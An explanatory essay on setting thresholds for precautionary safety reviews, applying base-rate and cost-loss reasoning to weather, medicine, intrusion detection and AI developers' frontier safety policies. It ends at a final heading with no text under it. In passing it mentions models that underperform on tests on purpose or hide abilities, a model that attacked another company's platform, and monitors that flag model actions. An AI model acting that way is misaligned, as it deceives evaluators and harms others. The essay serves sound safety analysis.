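# Setting thresholds for precautionary safety reviews when most alarms prove false

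## What is a trigger for precautionary review, and what counts as a false alarm?

A trigger for precautionary review is a rule that requires an organisation to start a review when a warning signal reaches or exceeds a set level, called the *trigger threshold*. The signal might be a test score, a sensor reading or a cluster of unusual illnesses. A *precautionary review* is a fuller and costlier assessment that begins because harm is possible, before anyone has shown harm. Weather services, hospitals, air traffic controllers and computer security teams all use similar alarms, and AI developers have written triggers into their safety policies.

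The hazards that justify precautionary review tend to be rare, and most alarms about rare hazards prove false even when the test behind them is good. An organisation can raise its threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then catch fewer real hazards. If it keeps the threshold low, it will carry out many reviews that find nothing, and its reviewers may take later alarms less seriously.

### From signal to protective action

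Different people usually make the decisions that lead from a signal to protective action. Someone chooses the signal and sets the threshold, ideally before any particular case arises. A person or a program then checks the signal against the threshold and raises the alarm if the signal crosses it. Reviewers work out whether the hazard is real. Finally, someone with authority over the activity decides whether to take protective action, such as delaying a release or ordering an evacuation.

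Computer security teams run this chain at high volume. In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks, software applies hundreds or thousands of detection rules to incoming data and queues the resulting alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how first-tier analysts sort the queue, second-tier analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and a third tier hunts for threats and does forensic work. The paper also cites research on disagreement between analysts and managers over priorities and tools. Such disagreement is plausible because the person who writes a detection rule may not be the one who reviews its alerts.

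*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) counts a slower and much larger case, from the United States in 1976, as an unnecessary precaution. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new influenza strain that resembled the virus of 1918, and one died. The trigger was the strain itself rather than a numerical threshold, because as far as anyone knew, a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. The Center for Disease Control held emergency meetings, and most of its advisory committee favoured mass vaccination. Its director, Dr Sencer, then set out four options in a memorandum, ranging from leaving the matter to drug companies to a federal purchase of 200 million doses. The White House budget office asked how likely the virus was to return, how serious an epidemic would be and whether scientists agreed. President Ford decided to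 vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million out of 200 million people received the vaccine, and no epidemic occurred.

One committee member had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until a clearer signal arrived. By some accounts, Sencer and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. The proposal would have kept the alarm at the preparation and review stage for longer. A false alarm that ends at that stage uses up money and staff time, while one that gets past review also brings the expense and harm of the protective action, which in 1976 included a vaccine budget of USD 135 million and some deaths.

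### Hits, misses and two meanings of "false alarm rate"

When an organisation screens a case, the hazard is either present or absent, and the alarm either sounds or stays silent, which gives four possible results. If the hazard is present, an alarm is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. If the hazard is absent, an alarm is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct silence*.

Suppose an AI developer screens 200 model versions a year with a quick test, a version being any new or updated model that it might release. Suppose 2% of the versions are hazardous, and the test flags 90% of the hazardous versions and 10% of the harmless ones. These numbers are inventions, not estimates of any real developer's position. An average year then looks like this:

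| | Hazardous version | Harmless version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 3.6 hits | 19.6 false alarms | 23.2 |
| **No alarm** | 0.4 misses | 176.4 correct silences | 176.8 |
| **Total** | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The fractions are averages over many years: 0.4 misses a year means that about two hazardous versions slip through every five years.

The 19.6 false alarms can be expressed as a percentage in two ways. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, which describes how the test performs. Here it is 10%, or 19.6 of the 196 harmless versions. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of alarms that are false, which is what a reviewer sees at work. Here it is about 84%, or 19.6 of the 23.2 alarms. The *precision* is one minus this ratio, so about 16% of alarms are true.

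Published research confuses the false-alarm rate with the false-alarm ratio often enough to mislead a careful reader. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction in a meteorology journal, replaced "rate" with "ratio" in an earlier paper and surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007. Of 26 articles that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. In computer security, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) defines the false-alarm rate as the chance of an alarm given no intrusion, but elsewhere uses "false alarm rate" for the false-alarm ratio of about 50% that a security officer faces.

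A threshold's *operating point* is its hit rate and false-alarm rate, which are 90% and 10% in the example. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Precision depends heavily on how common the hazard is, but the two rates do not.

### Why a good screen still gives mostly false alarms

The *base rate* is the share of all screened cases in which the hazard is present, 2% in the example. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for turning "how likely is an alarm, given a hazard?" into "how likely is a hazard, given an alarm?", then gives:

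precision = (*b* × *h*) ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.16. The calculation is easier in odds. There are 49 harmless versions for every hazardous one, and the test is nine times as likely to flag a hazardous version as a harmless one, so there are nine true alarms for every 49 false ones.

Axelsson made the classic case for taking this seriously. He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones that false positives far outnumber true positives. Most people guess a much higher figure, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

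He then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make the base rate 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are true. If its hit rate drops to 70%, precision falls to about 58%. But if it still catches every intrusion and its false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. He concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, and that even large differences in the hit rate matter little to precision.

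The same holds for the invented developer, though less brutally, because its base rate is a thousand times higher:

| Change to the example | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 19.6 | 16% |
| Hit rate of 100% | 4.0 | 19.6 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Base rate of 20% | 36.0 | 16.0 | 69% |
| Base rate of 0.2% | 0.4 | 20.0 | 2% |

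To reach the 1% false-alarm rate with the same test, a developer would have to raise the threshold, and the test would then catch fewer dangerous cases. A better test could reach that rate without missing more of them, but Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, because the dangerous condition is usually so rare.

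Axelsson's installation was hypothetical, and his base rate was a guess he thought reasonable. Later measurement supports his argument. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. But one site may not represent the industry, and the base rate of hazardous AI models could be very different from either figure.

An alarm with a precision of 16% is still informative. Before the test, a version has a 2% chance of being hazardous. An alarm raises that chance nearly eightfold, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. Axelsson found the absence of an alarm even more reassuring in his setting, again because hazards were so rare. But the developer's screen misses one in ten hazardous versions, so a version that raises no alarm offers little reassurance if each miss could do great damage. CAWCR, an Australian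 weather and climate research body, gives airport fog as a case where deliberate over-forecasting may be justified despite many false alarms, because the consequences of a miss are so serious.

### When an alarm sounds and no harm follows

So far we have assumed that someone knows which column of the table each case belongs in. We could stipulate this in the invented example, but a real developer sees only that an alarm sounded, a review took place, and nothing bad happened in the following months.

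*False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur when a warning is issued. This definition works tolerably for tornadoes, which nobody can prevent, but badly for precaution, which is meant to stop the event. It is safer to call an alarm false only if the hazard, meaning the condition that could cause harm, was absent. Under this definition, an alarm without harm can mean four different things.

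An alarm is false in the strict sense when **there was no hazard**, and a test can sometimes settle this. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Sandman (2014), a risk-communication consultant, wrote about airline passengers whom crews had taken off planes because they had flu-like symptoms and some connection to Africa. All of them had tested negative so far.

**The review or a safeguard averted the harm.** In this case the alarm was correct and the response worked. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators kept nitrites legal but ordered lower levels and an additive that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the compounds. Critics later listed the episode among the great unfounded health scares. Hansen and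 Tickner see it as good risk management, and the evidence they give favours their view, although nobody can measure how many cancers were prevented.

A **near miss** is an event in which harm was possible and only luck or a late defence prevented it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses the term only for good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues, while Mackie applies it to events that came without a warning. The broader definition given here is more useful for triggers, since a hazard can come close to causing harm whether or not an alarm sounded. People also disagree about which events qualify. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, very little radiation escaped and nobody died. According to Sandman, the public saw a serious accident and the nuclear industry saw a false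 alarm, and he suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss.

**Often nobody can tell whether an alarm was false.** The review may be inconclusive, the harm may take decades to appear, or a safeguard may go in before anyone can find out whether it was needed. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that writers had presented as needless government precaution. In about a third the risk was real, and in another third, including long-term mobile phone use, the science remained unsettled. Only four cases met their definition of a false positive: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize.

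Hansen and Tickner's count of four false positives in 88 cases is a poor measure of how often a low threshold would trigger a review of something harmless, so it does not support their conclusion that fear of false positives is misplaced where reviews are concerned. They count a case as false only if there is at least "high confidence" in the evidence of no harm, which excludes every doubtful case. They also count only regulatory measures and expressly leave out decisions to study a risk further, which is what a precautionary review is. For example, large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, so that alarm was false, but it is not among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

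Classifying alarms by outcome errs in the other direction. Suppose the hypothetical developer's reviewers make all 3.6 hazardous versions safe before release. A log that records every alarm without harm as false will then show a false-alarm ratio of 100%, and the better the reviewers are, the more pointless their work will look. The log can also omit misses, since a hazardous version that raises no alarm and by luck does no damage leaves no entry. Mackie compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake merely because the house never burned down. That is right about a single warning, but applied to thousands of warnings it would excuse any threshold.

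### Cry-wolf effect, alert fatigue and complacency

Human responses can weaken in several ways, and the terms for them are often confused. The *cry-wolf effect* is a weaker or slower response to alarms because earlier alarms were false. *Alert fatigue* is a weaker response because there are so many alerts, whether or not they are false. *Complacency* is checking too little because past experience suggests that nothing is wrong.

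Reviewers at the hypothetical developer get an alarm about every two weeks. One reviewer skims the latest case because the last five were false alarms, which is the cry-wolf effect. Another skims it because three other alarms arrived the same day. This is alert fatigue, and it would happen even if all three were real. A third stops spot-checking versions that raised no alarm because no release has ever caused trouble. This is complacency, which can develop without any false alarms. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) suggest that complacency can arise when managers count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards.

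Researchers on automation also distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is staying at ease when none does. The first two reviewers have a problem with compliance, and the third relies too much on silence. The two problems are mixed together in real workplaces and in definitions of alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues, for instance, say that alert fatigue sets in when the share of alerts that nobody gets to, the false-positive rate, or the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift exceeds what a site can tolerate. This definition may help a manager tell when a team is in trouble, but it cannot show whether fewer alerts or more accurate ones would help.

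## What triggers do AI developers use to start a fuller safety assessment?

The hypothetical developer screens every version with one quick test, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, rely on several signals: the time since the last assessment, the computing power used in training, test scores, and incidents in which a model misbehaves. Each company publishes a policy built around *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Finding out whether a model has reached such a level takes experts, time and money, so a developer also needs an easier way to decide when to look closely.

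### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) calls the company's main capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Google runs a full assessment against these levels before the first external release of a new frontier model, meaning one of its most advanced. The release triggers the assessment regardless of the model's test scores, although Google may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as a trial by a few trusted testers.

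Later versions of the same model get a lighter check. After each round of post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training, Google compares the result with the last version that went through a full assessment. It looks at the model's origins, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may run shortened danger tests to inform the second judgement, but no score determines it.

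The full versions of those tests, called "early warning evaluations", probe specific threats and estimate how close a model is to a critical level. Google also defines an "alert threshold" for each critical level, to flag when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches it, Google carries out a full precautionary review, in which it assesses how near the critical level is, analyses the risk with inside and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan.

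False alarms are harder to count when an alert is meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose an alert is triggered in March and reviewers find the model well short of that level. An improved version reaches it in July, two months before the next full assessment was due. The March alert was correct, but anyone who judged it in March would have recorded a false alarm.

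Google's response plan may also include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate" if the company judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Google does not specify whether the threshold would rise or fall, but after such a finding the natural update is upwards. Conversely, Google may adjust alert thresholds or test more often if rapid progress suggests that the buffer has become too small.

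Such a clause is useful because AI models usually gain ability from one version to the next, so once a model crosses a fixed threshold, its successors will probably cross it too. A weather service, by contrast, can keep the same tornado threshold for years because storms don't build on earlier ones. A fixed alert threshold for AI models would eventually trigger an alert for every new model, and reviewers would learn nothing from it. Google could avoid this by raising the threshold, or by keeping it and adding a higher one.

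The clause is weak because Google can move the alert threshold after learning which side of it a model is on, based on a judgement from the review that the alert started. It gives no number for "distant" or for the buffer, and does not name anyone who must approve the change. Changes to the framework as a whole follow a more formal process, in which Google reviews the document at least once a year and its corporate governance bodies review the updated version.

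### Anthropic's fixed intervals and Risk Reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started with much more mechanical triggers. Its first policy, from September 2023, called for a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a threefold rise in each is a ninefold rise overall.

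The first policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the point where tests should raise a warning and the capability threshold. Because this buffer is larger than the fourfold interval between tests, at least one test falls inside it. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so a test should give warning from 10 units onwards. In nearly the worst case, Anthropic tests at 9.9 units and finds nothing. The next test comes at 39.6 units, when effective compute can still grow by about half before it reaches 60.

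A fixed buffer works only if developers can predict where a test will start to give warning. On the web page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not explicitly aimed for a sixfold buffer in its tests for one domain. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. The company dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024.

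Anthropic changed its calendar trigger at the same time. Its latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the company said the delay had allowed better *elicitation*, which means drawing out everything a model can do. The new rule called for an assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated post-training improvements. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

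Anthropic made two other changes in 2024 that altered what a trigger did. Its first policy would automatically have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic made this capability a "checkpoint", which prompts further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, so an alarm would now lead to a review before any protective action. The company also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its teams to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It argued that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

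Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced much of this with regular Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is an example. New releases do not trigger a Risk Report, and the timing rules no longer mention compute.

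Two events trigger a separate published analysis between reports. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. The other is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misbehaviour in high-stakes settings or of automating research. Anthropic then has to publish within 30 days of the finding, but the model could have posed the greater risk for some time before Anthropic made the finding.

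Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research can also trigger outside review. The company will consider the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. If a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one external reviewer must examine the full text. Because expected progress counts, Anthropic can declare the threshold met before any existing model has done anything unusual. It declared the threshold met on that basis in November 2026, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

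Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to thresholds. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, and Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy with a list of differences. It revised the automated-research threshold in both April and July 2026, and in July it ruled that steady progress would not count even if progress would have been far slower without AI. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, so a stricter or looser reading of a phrase such as "significantly more capable" can change a threshold without a vote.

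### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to the hypothetical developer's two-stage screen. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" capability threshold. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens up a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.

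OpenAI starts a fuller assessment whenever it plans to deploy a new or changed system that could plausibly cross a capability threshold, unless it has already documented safeguards that address the resulting risks. This covers every frontier model it plans to release, and major new AI agents even if only its own staff will use them. A small update also triggers an assessment if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

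OpenAI first runs *scalable evaluations*, automated tests that measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may decide that no further action is needed. It may also find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a *deep dive*, which might involve expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

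The indicative threshold is weaker than a trigger threshold because a high score does not require a deep dive. The Safety Advisory Group can go straight to a decision, which saves time when the answer is obvious. But a tired or overloaded panel could explain away a high score more easily than if a review were mandatory.

The discretion is also useful because the group can request a deep dive on a model with low scores. OpenAI describes periodic deep dives as a way to validate the automated tests. A developer that reviews only high-scoring models learns about its tests' false alarms but not their misses. Deep dives on a sample of low-scoring models could reveal those misses, although the framework sets no schedule for them.

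OpenAI wants its evaluations to have both high precision and high recall (the hit rate), which is very hard to achieve for rare hazards. With the hypothetical developer's base rate of 2% and hit rate of 90%, a precision of 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, one-fiftieth of the rate in the example. A company that cannot build such a test has to accept lower precision or lower recall, and it should accept lower precision if a miss could kill thousands of people.

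OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which describe how harm might happen and form the basis for the capability thresholds. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The section on evaluations doesn't include the indicative scores or identify who sets them.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage. These reviews are tied to a decision, like Google's assessment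 before launch, so they also cover models that no test has flagged.

### How gaps between tests delay detection

A trigger based on the right signal can still start an assessment late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model an AI frontier that grows more dangerous over time while developers test it imperfectly. In their simulations, estimates of danger can be biased, and developers can learn late that an AI system has crossed a threshold. They trace both failures to uncertainty about how abilities will grow and to competition between developers. Their model is theoretical, so it shows how delays can arise but does not measure how long they are at any real company.

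A simpler calculation gives a feel for the size of the delay. Suppose an assessment takes place every *T* months, a model becomes hazardous at a random moment between two assessments, and each assessment detects the hazard with probability *h*. On average the first assessment comes *T*/2 months after the model becomes hazardous. Each failure to detect the hazard adds another *T* months, and the expected number of failures is (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*. Adding these together gives:

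average delay = *T* × (1 ÷ *h* − 1/2)

| Time between assessments | Hazards detected per assessment | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90% | 1.8 months |
| 3 months | 50% | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 90% | 3.7 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 9.0 months |

These numbers help in judging Anthropic's decision to test less often and more thoroughly. If an unhurried assessment detects 90% of hazards, the six-month interval gives the shorter delay only when a rushed assessment detects fewer than about 58%. Anthropic's changelog doesn't give detection rates for either interval, so readers can't use it to check whether the change helped. The formula assumes that each assessment has an independent chance of detecting a hazard. In practice, testers who miss a hazard because they lack the right elicitation method will probably miss it again next time, which strengthens the case for thoroughness.

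Long intervals between assessments are harder to justify when progress is fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an analysis by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, three months brings about as much progress as six months did before. A trigger based on effective compute adjusts for at least part of this automatically, because faster growth brings the next fourfold rise sooner, while a calendar trigger adjusts only if someone shortens the interval.

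### The errors each kind of trigger makes

Each signal tends to start some reviews for nothing and to overlook some hazards:

| Trigger | Typical needless review | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Calendar** | A model that has barely changed | A jump in ability soon after an assessment |
| **Compute** | A bigger model with no new dangerous ability | An ability gained through post-training, tools or better prompts |
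| **Test score** | A model that does well on the test but could not do the real task | A model that testers fail to draw out, or that underperforms on purpose |
| **Incident** | Odd behaviour with a harmless cause | An ability that nobody has yet used |

Dates don't indicate which versions are dangerous, so if the hypothetical developer chose versions for review by date alone, only 2% of its reviews would find a hazard, the same as the base rate, compared with 16% of reviews prompted by the quick test. But a date trigger doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, since no team can dispute that three months have passed, and the review starts even if a test is faulty.

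Compute is easy to plan around because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But it has become a somewhat less useful signal. By April 2025, OpenAI was reporting that advances in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, could produce new abilities with less training than before. A rule based on a fourfold increase in compute would trigger an assessment of such gains late or not at all.

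Test scores are the only one of these signals designed to measure dangerous ability directly, so they should give the best precision. Their main weakness is that a low score may reflect a poor test. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Scores can also become less reassuring as models improve. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its research-automation threshold, and trying to do so took more subjective judgement than the company wanted. It therefore committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier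 model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

Incident triggers can work far faster than any of these. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in 2026 after one of its models attacked another company's platform. Classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI designed the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. This speed requires extra compute, an overhead of about 20% according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

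Monitoring at this scale runs into the same base-rate problem as intrusion detection. If a classifier flagged 1% of a million harmless actions a day, and an investigator wrongly upheld one flag in 20, people would still receive 500 false alarms a day. Adding a stage helps, but a company also needs a rule for which alerts deserve a precautionary review, which need only a quick look and which it can safely drop. An incident trigger also comes late, because a model must first do something worrying, which may already be a near miss or worse.

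Developers can combine signals to offset these weaknesses, and the way they combine them matters a great deal. Anthropic's original policy started an assessment when either compute or the calendar called for one. Google repeats its assessment of an updated model only when two conditions hold together. Suppose the hypothetical developer adds a second signal as good as its quick test, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and suppose the two signals err independently:

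| Rule for starting a review | Hazards missed a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test alone | 0.40 | 19.6 | 16% |
| Either signal | 0.04 | 37.2 | 10% |
| Both signals | 0.76 | 2.0 | 62% |

Requiring both signals to trigger an assessment removes about nine-tenths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the misses. If either signal is enough, false alarms nearly double and nine-tenths of the misses disappear. Real signals would be less independent than this. Models built with more compute usually score higher on tests too, and a model that hides its abilities from one test may hide them from the next, so a second signal would usually change the results less than the table shows.

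## Where should the threshold sit if reviewers take every alarm seriously?

Adding a second signal changes the balance between misses and false alarms, but a developer still has to choose a balance. The right choice depends on how common hazards are, how many resources a review takes and how much harm a miss causes. It also depends on whether reviewers keep responding after many alarms prove false. We assume for now that they do, and that they treat the twentieth false alarm as carefully as the first.

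### The cost–loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a warning is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is present, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would prevent. Anyone who acts pays *C* whether or not the hazard is there. Anyone who does nothing loses *L* if it is there and nothing if it isn't, which averages out at *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

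*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

The right-hand side is the *cost–loss ratio*. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate it for Aesop's fable. They assume that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the shepherd boy, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio is $60 ÷ $600, or 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his cries could then be false. Roulston and Smith call this share the "false alarm rate", although it is a false-alarm ratio. The villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms, and the paper suggests that perhaps the boy's mistake was to overestimate how rational they were.

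The 90% is an upper limit, which the boy would reach only if he were never much more than 10% sure. If he were equally likely to arrive at any probability from 0 to 100%, about 45% of his cries would be false. A high false-alarm ratio is therefore compatible with a sensible threshold, but nobody can calculate either from the other without knowing how strong the signals usually are.

Suppose a review costs the hypothetical developer 1 unit and always catches a hazard, and a miss costs 100. The cost–loss ratio is then 1%. Before any test, each version has a 2% chance of being hazardous, so reviewing all 200 versions at a cost of 200 would be better than reviewing none and losing 400 on average. The quick test is useful because it can identify versions with less than a 1% chance of being hazardous, which the developer doesn't need to review.

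### From a probability to a test score

Most triggers use a score rather than a probability. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the difficulty of setting a threshold on a score with a simplified test for glaucoma, an eye disease that often comes with high pressure in the eye. In the example, normal eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Wherever a doctor puts the threshold between 10 and 40, some diseased eyes fall below it and some normal eyes above it. According to the *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), algorithms that screen air passengers have the same problem, because the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

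To apply the cost–loss rule to a score, the developer needs its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely that score is for a hazardous version than for a harmless one. Multiplying the odds of a hazard before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. With *b* as the base rate, the developer should review a version when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*) × (*C* ÷ (*L* − *C*))

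The first factor measures how rare hazards are. The second compares the two errors, since a false alarm wastes *C* and a miss costs *L* − *C* more than a review that catches the hazard. For the hypothetical developer, the right-hand side is 49 × 1/99, or about 0.5. The developer should therefore review some versions whose scores are more typical of harmless versions than of hazardous ones, because a miss is so much worse than a wasted review.

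The cost–loss ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, but the best score threshold does. The National Academies' appendix *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives the example of a cancer for which early detection adds half a year of life and a false positive subtracts a twentieth of a year. If 10% of those screened have the cancer, the best threshold catches 80% of cases and flags 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the best threshold catches 42% of cases and flags 1% of healthy people. A company that copies another's score threshold may therefore get a bad result, even if both use the same test and agree on how bad each kind of error is.

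The developer can also find the best threshold by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The best threshold is where the slope of the curve equals the right-hand side of the formula. This means the developer should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false-alarm rate adds at least half a point to the hit rate.

### Three thresholds compared

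Suppose the quick test offers three thresholds. The strict one catches 70% of hazardous versions and flags 2% of harmless ones, the middle one is the threshold used so far (90% and 10%), and the lax one catches 98% and flags 40%. The table gives the total yearly cost of reviews and misses for three values of a miss, with the costs of reviewing nothing and everything for comparison:

| Policy | Reviews a year | Misses a year | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 500 |
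|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 4.00 | 40 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Strict threshold | 6.7 | 1.20 | **19** | 127 | 607 |
| Middle threshold | 23.2 | 0.40 | 27 | **63** | 223 |
| Lax threshold | 82.3 | 0.08 | 83 | 90 | **122** |
| Review everything | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If one miss is as bad as 100 reviews, the middle threshold is best, even though 84% of its alarms are false. It takes about 16 more reviews than the strict threshold and prevents 0.8 more misses, equivalent to 80 reviews. The lax threshold would take another 59 reviews and prevent further misses equivalent to only 32. It becomes worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 500 reviews, and the strict threshold is enough if a miss is as bad as 10.

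Among the extra versions that only the lax threshold flags, about 0.5% are hazardous. This is below the 1% cost–loss ratio, so reviewing them costs more than it saves. Among the versions that the middle threshold flags but the strict one doesn't, 4.9% are hazardous, so reviewing them saves almost five times what it costs. A developer who looks only at average precision can miss this difference, because about 4.8% of all the lax threshold's alarms are true. That average includes high-scoring versions that the middle threshold would flag anyway.

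Doctors face a similar choice with mammograms. In an example from Swets and colleagues, following up every woman whose estimated chance of breast cancer is at least 5% catches 80% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95% but flags 50%. If 5% of the women examined had cancer (a figure chosen only for illustration), the lower threshold would add 38 false alarms for each extra cancer found. It would be better only if missing a cancer were more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

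The developer could also pick a threshold between the three. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the best threshold when the scores of harmless and hazardous versions follow two bell curves of equal width. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two peaks is the natural logarithm of the required likelihood ratio, divided by the distance between the peaks, with both distances in standard deviations. If a miss costs 100 and the curves fit the middle threshold's two rates, the best threshold catches about 94% of hazards and flags about 16% of harmless versions. The yearly cost falls from 63 to about 58, a small gain compared with the 64 units the developer saves by moving from strict to middle.

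### When reviews fail or reviewers run out of time

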